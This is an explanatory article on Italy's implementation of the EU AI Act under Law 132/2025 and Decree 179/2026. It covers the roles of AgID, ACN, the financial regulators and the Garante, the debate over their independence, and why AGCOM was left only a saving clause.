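# AGCOM's place beside AgID and ACN in Italy's AI Act governance

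## How Italy divided the AI Act's tasks among its authorities

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, meaning those used for purposes that the act lists as dangerous to safety or rights, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. It also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a synthetic picture. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the big general-purpose models, and the member states handle most of the remaining enforcement.

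Parliament gave the AI Act's main tasks to two government agencies, AgID and ACN, and gave AGCOM no enforcement role. AgID, the Agency for Digital Italy, steers the digitalisation of the public administration. ACN, the National Cybersecurity Agency, dates from 2021. Both answer to the Prime Minister's office. AGCOM, the communications regulator founded by Law 249/1997, oversees telecoms, broadcasting, online copyright and online platforms. AGCOM and the Garante, the data protection authority, are outside the government's chain of command, and Italian lawyers call such bodies independent authorities.

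Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority assesses, designates and monitors certifiers, the organisations that test certain AI systems before they go on sale. The market surveillance authority inspects AI systems that are on sale or in use, orders corrections and imposes fines. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the country's single contact point. These authorities must act independently and without bias, a requirement that soon caused a quarrel in Italy. Member states had to choose their authorities by 2 August 2025, and Italy did so about seven weeks late.

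### Article 20 of Law 132/2025

Parliament divided the AI Act's tasks among Italy's authorities in Article 20 of Law 132/2025 of 23 September 2025, which was published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

Paragraph 1 makes AgID and ACN the "national authorities for artificial intelligence" and splits the work between them. AgID promotes innovation and is responsible for the bodies that certify AI systems. ACN supervises AI systems, with powers to inspect and impose penalties. It also promotes AI in cybersecurity, so it must encourage part of the industry it supervises. The two agencies jointly run "sandboxes", where companies can test AI systems under supervision before launch. For sandbox trials, they must consult the Ministry of Defence on systems with both civilian and military uses, and the Ministry of Justice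 on systems for the courts.

Paragraph 2 states the same split in the AI Act's terms. AgID is the notifying authority, and ACN is the market surveillance authority and the single contact point. The one exception is finance, where Banca d'Italia (the central bank), CONSOB (the securities regulator) and IVASS (the insurance supervisor) are market surveillance authorities in their own fields. This exception follows Article 74(6) of the AI Act, which leaves the high-risk systems of financial firms to the authorities that already supervise those firms, provided that the system is directly connected with the financial service.

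Paragraph 3 creates the coordination committee at the Prime Minister's office. It has three members: the director general of AgID, the director general of ACN, and the head of the Prime Minister's own Department for Digital Transformation. Senior representatives of Banca d'Italia, CONSOB and IVASS join when the agenda touches their business. Nobody gets a fee. AGCOM and the Garante have no seat, although the same paragraph obliges AgID and ACN to cooperate with the independent authorities in general. (Article 19 of the law sets up another coordination committee, which is easy to confuse with this one. It consists of ministers, with the Prime Minister or a delegate in the chair, and it steers publicly funded bodies and foundations working on digital innovation. It does not coordinate the enforcers.)

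Paragraph 4 is a saving clause. It preserves the existing powers of the Garante, and of AGCOM as Digital Services Coordinator (the national supervisor for the EU's Digital Services Act), without adding to them. Paragraph 5 gives AgID a place on the Nucleo per la cybersicurezza, the government's inter-ministerial unit for cyber crises.

### From the law to Decree 179/2026

Article 20 names the authorities responsible but doesn't specify how they should do the work. Parliament delegated that to the government, which issued Decree 179/2026 of 7 October 2026. The decree was published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale on 8 October and took effect on 23 October, according to *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* from the legal information site Studio Cataldi. The Italian government's June 2026 draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo*, gives the most detailed description of how the system works.

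The draft had 51 articles, while Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), a digest of an article in the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, counts 54 in the final text. The division of tasks seems unchanged, since Studio Cataldi cites the same article numbers for the same tasks up to Article 17. The added articles therefore probably come later in the text, where the draft also places the fines (Articles 20 to 25). The procedural details and amounts below are from the June draft, and the final text may differ, especially on the amounts.

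**AgID and the certifiers.** AgID assesses organisations that want to certify AI systems, designates them and notifies them to the Commission and the other member states (hence the EU term "notified body"). It then monitors them through periodic and extraordinary audits. If a certifier falls short, AgID can limit, suspend or withdraw its designation, but must hear its side first. Certifiers pay for these checks. Under the government's draft, AgID may also rely on Italy's national accreditation body, which already vets other kinds of certifiers.

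Most of ACN's inspection powers come from an existing EU product safety law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regolamento (UE) 2019/1020* (2019), which lets inspectors demand technical documents, enter business premises, inspect without notice and buy samples under a false identity. The draft also lets ACN check real-world trials of AI systems, remotely or on site, with or without notice. The Prime Minister must set out by decree, on a proposal from ACN, how the agency uses these powers.

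ACN can open a case on its own initiative or after a company reports a serious incident, another authority sends a report, or someone makes a complaint that is not plainly baseless. The wording does not exclude reports from AGCOM. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the AI Act may complain, and ACN's director general sets the procedure.

ACN can then take several corrective measures under the AI Act. If a system breaks the rules and endangers health, safety or rights, ACN can order the company to fix it, withdraw it from the market or recall it (Article 79). It can overrule a company that has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk (Article 80). It can also act against a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous (Article 82), and against formal failures such as a missing CE mark or declaration of conformity (Article 83).

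**Credit and insurance.** Banca d'Italia supervises high-risk systems in lending and other banking services, CONSOB those in investment services, and IVASS those in insurance. Their powers over the firms they supervise are of the same kind as ACN's. CONSOB may have little to do at first, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but nothing specific to investment services. The three regulators supervise only systems tied to the financial service itself. ACN supervises everything else that a bank does with AI, and the draft obliges ACN to work with the financial regulators, through written agreements if necessary. Bank and insurance customers can also take complaints about breaches of the AI Act to the existing out-of-court dispute schemes for finance, if the firm belongs to one.

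The Garante is also a market surveillance authority, but the decree limits its role to high-risk systems in areas such as policing, border control and justice. Including the Garante, there are five such authorities.

A toy or medical device that contains AI falls under both the AI Act and the older safety law for that product. Inspectors, usually in a ministry, already enforce the older law. The government's draft requires ACN and the product regulator to supervise these products jointly. A product regulator that finds AI during an ordinary check must promptly tell ACN. If the two disagree over which of them is competent, they use Italy's existing procedure for conflicts between product regulators.

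The coordination committee, which has three members, two of whom run the agencies it coordinates, has a broader role than Article 20 suggested. It may issue common guidance for the agreements between all these authorities and for the guidelines they publish. It also sets the priorities of the Italian sandbox, including the order in which companies are admitted.

### The fines

AgID fines certifiers and anyone who gives it false information. ACN, the financial regulators and the Garante fine everyone else, each in its own field. The comparison below shows the ceilings in the June draft beside those in Article 99 of the AI Act. Each ceiling is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

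| Breach | June 2026 draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35m or 7% | €35m or 7% |
| Duties of providers (those who develop a system and market it) | €15m or 3% | €15m or 3% |
| Duties of a foreign provider's representative in the EU | €12m or 2% | €15m or 3% |
| Duties of importers | €10m or 2% | €15m or 3% |
| Duties of distributors | €7m or 1% | €15m or 3% |
| Transparency (chatbots, synthetic content) | €5m or 1.5% | €15m or 3% |
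| Duties of certifiers | €3m or 1.5% | €15m or 3% |
| Duties of deployers (organisations that use a system) | €1m or 0.5% | €15m or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5m or 1% | €7.5m or 1% |

The government kept the EU ceiling on fines for banned practices, for providers and for false information, and lowered it in all other cases. For deployers it fell from €15 million to €1 million. Some grading is sensible, since a shop that misuses a purchased tool has usually done less harm than the company that built it badly. But deployers include large employers and public bodies, and many of the harms the AI Act is meant to prevent happen when deployers use AI systems. It is also arguable whether a member state may go this far below the EU figures. Article 99 sets fines of "up to" a given sum, which allows lower fines in particular cases but perhaps not a lower general ceiling.

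Individuals face half these ceilings. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies rather than the higher. For minor breaches, the authority can order the company to stop instead of fining it. If the breach is already over, the authority can instead publish a statement naming the offender. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to a third more, but not above the ceiling. The authorities publish their penalties online, leaving out names in some sensitive cases.

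Revenue from AgID's fines goes into AgID's budget, and revenue from ACN's fines goes into the fund that finances ACN, in both cases mainly to pay for their AI work. This helps two agencies that have new duties, but it also gives them a financial interest in imposing fines.

### A recruitment tool, from certification to fine

Suppose an Italian software company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Hiring is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the tool must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including good-quality training data, technical documentation, logging and human oversight.

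Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider of a hiring system checks its own product through "internal control". It compiles the documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, puts on the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Outside certification is mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already needed an independent check, such as many medical devices. AgID, though prominent in Article 20 of Italy's AI law, has no role in overseeing a hiring system. No authority checks the system before it is sold, so public control depends entirely on what ACN does afterwards.

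An employer that buys the tool becomes its deployer. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and inform staff and candidates. Under Decree 179/2026, AI cannot decide whom to hire, discipline or dismiss, according to Zazoom's *L’intelligenza artificiale non può decidere chi assumere sanzionare o licenziare* (2026), a digest of a piece from the news site Linkiesta.

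Suppose a rejected candidate suspects that the tool marks down women who have taken parental leave, and complains to ACN. Unless the complaint is plainly baseless, ACN opens a case. It asks the provider for the documentation and test results, asks the employer for the logs, and may visit either of them. If the documents and tests do not settle the matter, ACN can demand the source code under the AI Act. If it finds that the provider never examined its training data for bias, ACN can order a correction within a set time, normally no more than 15 working days, and can take the tool off the market if the provider does nothing.

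A provider with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €3 million and the higher figure applies. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million can be fined up to €120,000. If the employer also broke the rules, for example by having nobody check the rankings, and has a turnover of €600 million, it could be fined up to €3 million under the draft, compared with €18 million under the AI Act's own figures.

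If the employer were a bank, ACN would still handle the case, because hiring clerks is not a financial service. Banca d'Italia would only cooperate. The Garante could open a separate case about the candidates' personal data under the data protection rules, which the saving clause does not affect.

### What applies when

None of this can happen to a recruitment tool yet, because Italy has a supervisor for high-risk systems but the duties it will supervise have not started. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. Three and a half weeks earlier, the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act to simplify its application. The high-risk duties have moved to 2027 (Fabi, 2026, *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*). The Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest start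 for the listed uses, which include hiring.

Meanwhile, ACN has other parts of the AI Act to enforce. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and one prohibits hiring tools that claim to read candidates' emotions from video interviews, regardless of their documentation. The transparency duties for chatbots and AI-made content started on schedule on 2 August 2026. According to Tremolada (2026), in *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?*, systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to begin marking their synthetic output, and a new ban took effect that same day on AI systems for making child abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. In Italy, ACN, a cybersecurity agency, is generally responsible for enforcing these rules against the companies that build such systems, while AGCOM oversees the platforms where the images circulate.

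## The dispute over independence and the data protection authority's bid

ACN and AgID both answer to the Prime Minister's office, and critics say that Italy broke the AI Act by giving them the main tasks. The complaint rests on one sentence in Article 70, which requires national authorities to "exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias". Most of the dispute is about how much distance from a government "independently" requires, which the act does not specify.

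### Who appoints and who can dismiss

Under the 2021 decree-law that created ACN, the Prime Minister appoints and dismisses its director general, after a cabinet decision. The term lasts up to four years and can be extended by up to four more. The Prime Minister's office also chooses the head of AgID.

Each house of Parliament elects two of the Garante's four members for a single seven-year term. EU data protection law allows their dismissal only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. AGCOM's members also serve seven years. Parliament elects all of them except the president, whom the Prime Minister proposes and parliamentary committees must approve.

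So politicians choose the leaders of both kinds of body, and a vote in Parliament does not keep the parties out. After the appointments, a Prime Minister who dislikes a decision by the Garante has to accept it until the members' terms run out, but has some power over the career of the person in charge of an ACN investigation.

### The case against the agencies

Three digital rights groups, Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes, objected to AgID before the government presented its bill. In *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell’Autorità Nazionale per l’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2024), they asked for a new independent authority. Its members would be chosen through a transparent parliamentary procedure, and no minister would answer for its decisions. Members would serve longer than a parliamentary term, as they do at ANAC, the anti-corruption authority, where terms last six years compared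 with Parliament's five. The groups also thought AgID already had enough to do with electronic health records, digital identity and the European digital wallet.

The government instead chose AgID and ACN. Critics argue that because the government directs both agencies and also uses and promotes AI, it is inspecting itself when ACN inspects a public body's AI system.

The legal status of AgID and ACN supports the claim that the government directs them. In an update to their paper, Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes (2025) describe the two agencies as bodies that carry out public policy along the government's lines, under leaders whom the Prime Minister's office picks at its discretion. It is harder to say whether the government would also steer individual investigations, because ACN's detailed powers date only from October 2026 and there is hardly any record to judge by.

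In *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act*, Bokszczanin-Gołaś (2026) calls the government a substantial deployer of AI systems in public administration, which AgID helps to digitalise. ACN uses AI for national security, and the government's 2024 bill excluded that use from the law's scope, according to the data protection authority's opinion on the bill, *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge* (Garante Privacy, 2024).

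Teresa Numerico, a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, told a committee of the Chamber of Deputies on 21 July 2026 that AgID and ACN would have to check the same executive that decides who runs them. She called this a "dangerous short circuit" between controllers and controlled (Numerico, 2026, *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull’atto del Governo n. 421*). She would have preferred a single autonomous agency that consults the other authorities but does the work alone, because she thinks divided powers invite delay and lawsuits. The AI Act does not require a single body. *Le autorità nazionali per l'intelligenza artificiale* (Speziale, 2026), a University of Bologna essay, also criticises the choice of AgID and ACN under Article 70, compares Italy with France, and calls for genuinely independent oversight of high-risk systems.

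This argument is strongest for public services. If a ministry uses AI to decide who gets a welfare benefit, ACN supervises the system, and both the ministry and ACN answer to the same cabinet. The argument is weaker for a private company's recruitment tool, because the government has no system of its own to protect, though it may favour a particular company. It mostly fails for policing, border control and the courts, where the state's use of AI can do the most damage, because the Garante supervises those systems.

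Two provisions of the June 2026 draft decree would bring the government closer to ACN's daily work. One has the Prime Minister set out by decree how ACN uses its powers. This is probably the critics' best evidence, because the Prime Minister would set the procedures ACN follows when it inspects the government. However, the Prime Minister's decree would a set general rules rather than give orders in particular cases. ACN would propose it, and the Prime Minister could not use it to abolish ACN's powers, which come from EU law. Its effect on ACN's independence will depend largely on its content. Rules about notice periods would be harmless, but requiring ACN to get approval from the Prime Minister's office before inspecting ministries would be very hard to reconcile with Article 70.

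The draft also lets the coordination committee, which consists of the two agency heads and a senior official of the Prime Minister's office, issue common guidance for the authorities' agreements and guidelines. That could let government appointees guide Banca d'Italia and the Garante, which are supposed to be free of government instructions. This is a smaller worry because, as Bokszczanin-Gołaś points out, the committee cannot make binding decisions. She considers this a flaw, since it leaves nobody able to settle a conflict between authorities.

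### What the Commission told Italy

The critics often cite the European Commission's detailed opinion C(2024)7814, a formal warning that Italy's bill might conflict with EU law. The Commission issued it in early November 2024, after Italy had notified parts of the bill under a procedure that lets the Commission examine national technical rules before a parliament adopts them.

According to the three groups' update, the Commission reminded Italy that its AI authorities must meet the independence standard in Directive 2016/680, the EU's law on data protection in policing and criminal justice. The directive requires a supervisor to act with full independence, resist outside pressure, and neither seek nor accept instructions. The supervisor must also have its own staff and a separate public budget. *AI Legislation*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also reports that the Commission stressed the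 independence of national AI authorities, but it does not name the standard.

Other lawyers describe the Commission's opinion as narrower. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, relied on a parliamentary record and found that the formal objections concerned two other parts of the bill, the preference for data centres on Italian soil and the labelling rules for AI-made content. Both accounts could be correct if the Commission made its remark on independence as a comment, separate from its formal objections. The remark would then carry less legal weight than the critics give it.

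The Commission's remark may also have covered fewer systems than the three groups think. The AI Act itself refers to Directive 2016/680 in Article 74(8), which deals with high-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and elections. For these systems, a member state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the directive's conditions. If the Commission meant only these systems, Italy did what it asked by giving them to the Garante. The three groups read the remark as applying to every national AI authority and conclude that it excludes government agencies altogether. They concede, however, that the directive allows a government to appoint the supervisor's members.

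Parliament amended the bill after the opinion but left AgID and ACN in place. Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, reports that the Senate deleted the labelling article, softened the preference for Italian data centres, and adopted the EU definition of an AI model. She discusses no changes to the authorities' independence. Three opposition senators, Basso, Nicita and Sensi, had meanwhile turned the groups' ideas into a rival bill for a national authority for AI and neurotechnologies.

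The groups had changed their plan slightly by then. During the hearings on the government's bill, they proposed creating a new independent body for notification and giving market surveillance to AGCM, the competition authority (not to be confused with AGCOM). This would have kept the two roles in separate bodies while placing both outside the government.

### The defence

The government has the better case on the wording of the AI Act. Recital 153 lets each state choose authorities to suit its "organisational characteristics and needs", as Pinto (2025) notes in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, provided that the authorities meet the act's requirements. Article 70 requires them to "exercise their powers" independently, but it does not say that they must be independent authorities in the Italian sense.

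The EU product safety law behind ACN's inspection powers also uses the phrase to describe the authorities that check toys and machinery, and in many countries those authorities are ministries. If the phrase ruled out government bodies, much of Europe's product safety enforcement would have been unlawful for years.

Article 74(8) also supports this reading, because it sets a stricter standard of independence for policing, borders, justice and elections. The EU's lawmakers would hardly have needed to add that standard if Article 70 already required as much for every AI system. Bokszczanin-Gołaś argues that Article 70(2) requires market surveillance authorities to have organisational, functional and financial independence, but that paragraph is about notifying the Commission, publishing contact details and naming the single contact point.

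A Prime Minister who told ACN to drop a case against a ministry would surely violate Article 70. But ACN's director general has little protection against such pressure, and far less than a member of the Garante has. The choice of the agencies is probably lawful, but the arrangement relies on the government not to interfere in the cases where it has the most to lose.

Technical skill is the other main argument for the agencies. Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires staff who understand AI, data and cybersecurity. Parisini and Dervishaj (2025), in *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act*, credit AgID with experience in technical standards and public bodies' adoption of technology, and think the choice of ACN reflects a view of AI as closely tied to digital security. Existing bodies can also start sooner than a new one, which would have had to compete with private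 employers for specialists. But Article 70(3) also requires expertise in data protection and fundamental rights, and a cybersecurity agency may lack staff who can recognise a discriminatory hiring tool.

The government has presented its choice as a sensible division of labour. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the Department for Digital Transformation drew up the framework, which gives "distinct but complementary roles" to two agencies already working in the digital sector. Replying to senators in July 2025, undersecretary Alessio Butti stressed the government's openness to all parties and called the bill a starting point for further measures (Senato, 2025). Neither point answers the objection that the government would be supervising itself.

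Some, but not all, other member states have made similar choices. Parisini and Dervishaj, whose survey stops in April 2025, group Italy with Hungary and Poland as countries that give both main tasks to bodies under government control. Hungary planned a new AI council under its economy minister. Poland's draft created a commission whose chair the Prime Minister appoints, though Bokszczanin-Gołaś notes that it gives the members fixed terms. Parisini and Dervishaj think this model may allow faster decisions, but they too ask how it fits with Article 70.

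Unlike Italy, Lithuania has its independent communications regulator supervise the market, while a government innovation agency handles the certifiers. Germany's draft gave market surveillance to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms. Both regulators are counterparts of AGCOM, which did not get that role in Italy. Luxembourg's bill made the data protection commission the default supervisor, roughly the role the Garante wanted in Italy.

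France is the critics' usual comparison, but its list of AI authorities includes the economy ministry's consumer protection directorate and the national cybersecurity agency as well as CNIL, the independent data protection authority. Italy's use of government bodies is therefore not unusual, though giving so much of the general work to a cybersecurity agency is more so.

### The Garante's bid for the general role

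On 25 March 2024, less than two weeks after the European Parliament approved the AI Act, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, wrote to Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and the speakers of both houses of the Italian parliament. The letter, the Garante Privacy's *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i.a.* (2024), proposed that Italy give the Garante the functions in Article 70 and leave the general promotion of AI and the detailed rule-making to the government.

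Stanzione argued mainly from the Garante's existing role in regulating automated decisions. The Garante already enforces Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which restricts decisions that a computer makes about people without human involvement. A bank's loan algorithm or an employer's ranking tool therefore fell within its remit long before the AI Act. The EU's data protection authorities had made the same proposal for the whole Union in a 2021 joint opinion.

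He also argued that appointing the Garante would simplify administration, because companies would deal with a single authority. Most AI systems use personal data, he said, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and its founding treaty reserve the supervision of personal data for an independent authority. Italy therefore could not take that job away from the Garante, and choosing another body for the AI Act would leave companies with two authorities, overlapping paperwork and possible disputes over competence.

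In the letter, Stanzione also suggested that the Garante could authorise police use of live facial recognition in public places. The AI Act allows such use only in narrow cases and requires authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority.

The argument works well for a recruitment tool, which ACN and the Garante could both examine under the system Italy chose. It works less well for AI that controls a machine or a power grid and may process no personal data. For such systems, the Garante would have had to learn product safety from scratch, just as ACN now has to learn about discrimination. The digital rights groups did not support the Garante's bid either. They wanted to use its experience, but said AI raises questions of ethics, safety and economic impact that go well beyond personal data.

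By August 2024 the government clearly preferred AgID and ACN, and the Garante adjusted its requests. In its opinion on the bill, it noted that choice and repeated its view from March. It then asked for a seat on the coordination committee and a broader clause protecting its existing powers. It also asked that AgID and ACN send it the files of any case that raised a data protection issue and seek its opinion. Law 132/2025 includes a clause protecting the Garante's powers and a general duty of cooperation, but does not give it a seat on the committee.

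### The narrower role and Stanzione's requests in 2026

In its opinion on the draft decree, Garante Privacy (2026) noted that the draft makes it a market surveillance authority only for the AI systems covered by Article 74(8). These include police facial recognition, tools for assessing asylum applications, software that helps judges research facts and law, and systems meant to influence an election or the way people vote.

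Stanzione spoke about this role to a joint session of two Chamber committees in July 2026. *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* records his continuing regret that the Garante was not given the general role, which he said would have reduced administrative burdens. He told the deputies that the AI Act required Italy to give the Garante the narrower role. Strictly speaking, Italy could have chosen another body with the same guarantees of independence, but the Garante already had them.

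Most of his requests concerned gaps in the draft. He asked for an express power to issue guidelines, recommendations and good practices on the systems the Garante supervises. He also noted that the draft's provisions on sanctions referred each of the other authorities to its own procedural rules but omitted the Garante's, so he asked for a reference to Article 166 of Italy's privacy code, including the paragraph on where the money from fines goes.

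His point about the sandbox had a stronger legal basis. The draft left the Garante out of sandbox projects that use personal data, although Article 57(10) of the AI Act requires states to involve their data protection authorities in them. Because an EU regulation applies directly, AgID and ACN would have to involve the Garante even if the decree never mentioned it.

Stanzione also raised a problem that few others had noticed. Under the AI Act, the Article 74(8) supervisor must certify certain biometric systems before the police or immigration authorities can use them. The Garante may therefore have to approve a facial recognition system and later inspect it, which is an uncomfortable position for a body that promotes itself as impartial. Stanzione did not object to the double role, but he wanted the decree to make the state liable for certification mistakes so that the Garante would not have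 to take out insurance.

The final decree has three more articles than the draft, so the government may have accepted some of these requests. The government did not reopen the main question, and ACN kept the general role.

Finally, the draft allowed no new spending, and Stanzione described a "dramatic" and growing gap between the Garante's duties and its resources, especially its staff, which he called very small even compared with those of its counterparts abroad. That gap complicates the case for the Garante's original bid, since the general role would have brought far more work. It also leaves police and border AI under the supervision of an authority that calls its funding insufficient. The government could not have solved this in the decree, because Article 27 of Law 132/2025 already ruled out extra spending.

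## How AGCOM was written into and out of the legislation

The AI bill that the government presented to the Senate in 2024, AS 1146, already named AgID and ACN as the national AI authorities. Its Article 23 would also have had AGCOM regulate how broadcasters and video-sharing platforms label AI-made content. The Senate removed that article in March 2025, and since then AGCOM has appeared in the legislation only in a saving clause.

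### The labelling duties in the 2024 bill

Article 23 would have amended Italy's audiovisual code, Legislative Decree 208/2021, which AGCOM enforces. It covered news and other factual content that AI had generated or altered so that false things looked real. According to Agrati, such content had to carry the letters "IA", Italian for AI, at the start and end of the broadcast. A watermark was acceptable only if viewers could clearly see it. For audio, the broadcaster could use spoken announcements or another technology that let listeners recognise the content as artificial. Plainly satirical or creative programmes were exempt.

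Video-sharing platforms would have had to protect the public from the same kind of content and let people who upload a video declare that they had used AI. AGCOM would have promoted codes of conduct with broadcasters and platforms, and punished breaches under the audiovisual code. The article only extended AGCOM's supervision of businesses it already regulated, and gave it no power over the companies that build AI systems.

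### Why the Senate dropped Article 23

The European Commission objected to these duties in its detailed opinion of 4 November 2024 because they overlapped with the EU's own transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act. Agrati explains that, under case law going back to 1973, a state may not copy a regulation into national law, and may add detail only where the regulation leaves it room.

Article 23 went further than the EU's Article 50, which requires AI companies to make synthetic output detectable and those who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Article 50 does not prescribe the letters "IA" or where they appear in a programme. A channel broadcasting in both Italy and France would have needed a special label for its Italian viewers.

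Italy could have pointed to Article 50(6), which leaves intact other transparency duties that national law imposes on deployers. A broadcaster that uses AI to make a news report is a deployer. The duties on platforms would have been harder to defend, because the Digital Services Act already harmonises much of what states may demand of them.

When the Senate's two rapporteurs presented the bill on the floor, they went through it article by article without explaining the deletion or mentioning labels, according to the transcript, the Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025). A draft of their amendments from that month, *Bozza Em.ti Relatori Ddl IA AS 1146* (2025), contains no proposal to delete Article 23. On 11 March, according to minutes of the Senato della Repubblica (2025), one rapporteur opposed most of the amendments to the article or asked senators to withdraw them,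 but reserved her opinion on one. The bill reached the floor eight days later without the article.

Agrati attributes the deletion to the Commission's opinion, and she is very probably right, since the Senate softened the data centre provision too. On 18 March, the committees also approved a clause under which the Italian law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). A compulsory "IA" mark would have been hard to reconcile with that clause, now Article 3(5) of Law 132/2025.

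But the Commission's objection explains only why the labelling duties were removed, not why AGCOM lost its role altogether. Parliament could have dropped the "IA" mark and still had AGCOM enforce Article 50 for broadcasters and platforms, just as it gave the financial regulators a role in their own fields. Instead, it left that enforcement with ACN.

Article 4 of the law, as published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, retains some of the original concern with media. It requires that the use of AI in news not harm media freedom and pluralism, or the completeness and impartiality of information. AGCOM ordinarily deals with these matters, but Article 4 does not name an authority to enforce the requirement.

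*Bozza Em.ti Relatori Ddl IA AS 1146* includes a rapporteurs' amendment that would have addressed the coordination committee's lack of media expertise by adding the head of the government's Department for Information and Publishing. The stated reason was that AI matters more and more to the information sector. AGCOM was the obvious alternative, since it knows the sector and doesn't answer to the Prime Minister. Parliament gave neither a seat.

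### Lasorella's requests in May 2025

AGCOM's president, Giacomo Lasorella, put the regulator's case at a parliamentary hearing on 6 May 2025, while the Chamber of Deputies was examining the Senate's text. The Garante's president had sought general competence over AI a year earlier, but Lasorella did not. He called the deletion of Article 23 a step back and asked Parliament either to mention AGCOM's powers expressly or to give AGCOM a seat on the coordination committee when matters within AGCOM's remit came up.

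Two months before Lasorella requested a seat, an amendment by the Senate's rapporteurs, printed with the March minutes, had given the financial regulators the right to attend. He wanted much the same for communications. His case was a little weaker because the financial regulators are market surveillance authorities and need to coordinate with ACN on the AI Act, a task AGCOM did not have after the Senate's deletion.

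The final Article 20 gave AGCOM no seat and expressly mentioned only some of its powers. It preserves AGCOM's competences, tasks and powers "as Digital Services Coordinator", while the same sentence preserves the Garante's powers without any such qualification. The article does not mention AGCOM's powers over broadcasting and online copyright, which come from other laws.

### Supervisor, committee participant or holder of saved powers

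Suppose someone uses a commercial video generator to make a fake video of a mayor, and the video spreads on a platform a week before a local election. As market surveillance authority, ACN can act against the company that provides the generator, for instance if the generator's output lacks the machine-readable marking that Article 50 requires. AGCOM could have done this itself if Parliament had given it that role for media.

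With a seat on the coordination committee, AGCOM could have pressed for guidance under which ACN alerts it to deepfake cases before an election, and it would have learned earlier what AgID and ACN were planning. The seat would have given AGCOM no power over the company, and because the committee can't issue binding decisions, AGCOM would have had to persuade the two agencies. It would still have been useful, because AGCOM deals with the same videos from the platform's side.

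The saving clause gives AGCOM neither of these. It lets AGCOM keep using its Digital Services Act powers against the platform, as it could before Italy had an AI law. The clause would mainly help if a platform argued that Law 132/2025 had moved everything about AI to ACN, because AGCOM could then cite paragraph 4 in its defence. To get information about ACN's cases, AGCOM has to rely on the agencies' general duty to cooperate with independent authorities.

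### The 2026 draft decree

The government had a chance to revisit AGCOM's position in the decree on the authorities' powers, which it sent to Parliament in draft on 3 July 2026. In the covering letter, printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the minister for relations with Parliament, Luca Ciriani, asked the committees to start work before all the opinions had arrived. He listed the Garante, ACN, AgID and the joint conference of the state, regions and local authorities as the bodies whose opinions were still missing, but did not mention AGCOM.

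Article 12 of the draft kept the law's arrangement, including the words "as Digital Services Coordinator". The draft's explanatory report describes a specific duty for the AI authorities, the financial regulators and the Garante to coordinate and promptly share information with one another, but doesn't mention AGCOM in that passage.

The explanatory report justifies the separate supervisors for finance and for policing, borders and justice by their specific expertise. The same reasoning could apply to AGCOM and the media, but the AI Act provides for financial supervisors and data protection authorities in those fields and has no similar provision for media regulators. Italy was free to include a media regulator, though nothing in EU law encouraged it to.

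AGCM, the competition authority, was in a similar position. In *Memoria del Presidente dell’Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato*, its president, Saverio Valentino, told the Chamber's committees on 22 July 2026 that AGCM should join the coordination committee whenever a discussion concerned its powers, directly or indirectly. Much as Lasorella had in 2025, he asked for a part in coordination rather than a supervisory role under the AI Act. He cited AGCM's AI cases in support. The authority had ordered interim measures to restore rival chatbots' access to WhatsApp, before the European Commission took over the investigation. It had also closed cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova over misleading information about their chatbots' errors, after the companies offered commitments.

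A week later, on 29 July, the Chamber's transport and productive activities committees approved the draft with observations. Ance's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a summary by the builders' association, reports that the committees wanted small companies and start-ups to have real access to the AI sandbox, with help preparing their documents, and wanted to link the sandbox to Europe's existing digital innovation hubs. The summary mentions no observation on AGCOM, though a builders' association would have had little reason to report one. Ance notes that the observations take effect only if the government adopts them.

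Even if the final decree reworded Article 12, AGCOM would still have the saving clause in Article 20 of the law, which doesn't depend on the decree.

### The list of fundamental rights bodies

AGCOM could also gain some access to AI cases through Article 77 of the AI Act, which covers public bodies that enforce EU rules protecting fundamental rights. These bodies can obtain the documentation the act requires for a high-risk system when they need it for their own work. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. Each member state had to publish a list of these bodies by 2 November 2024.

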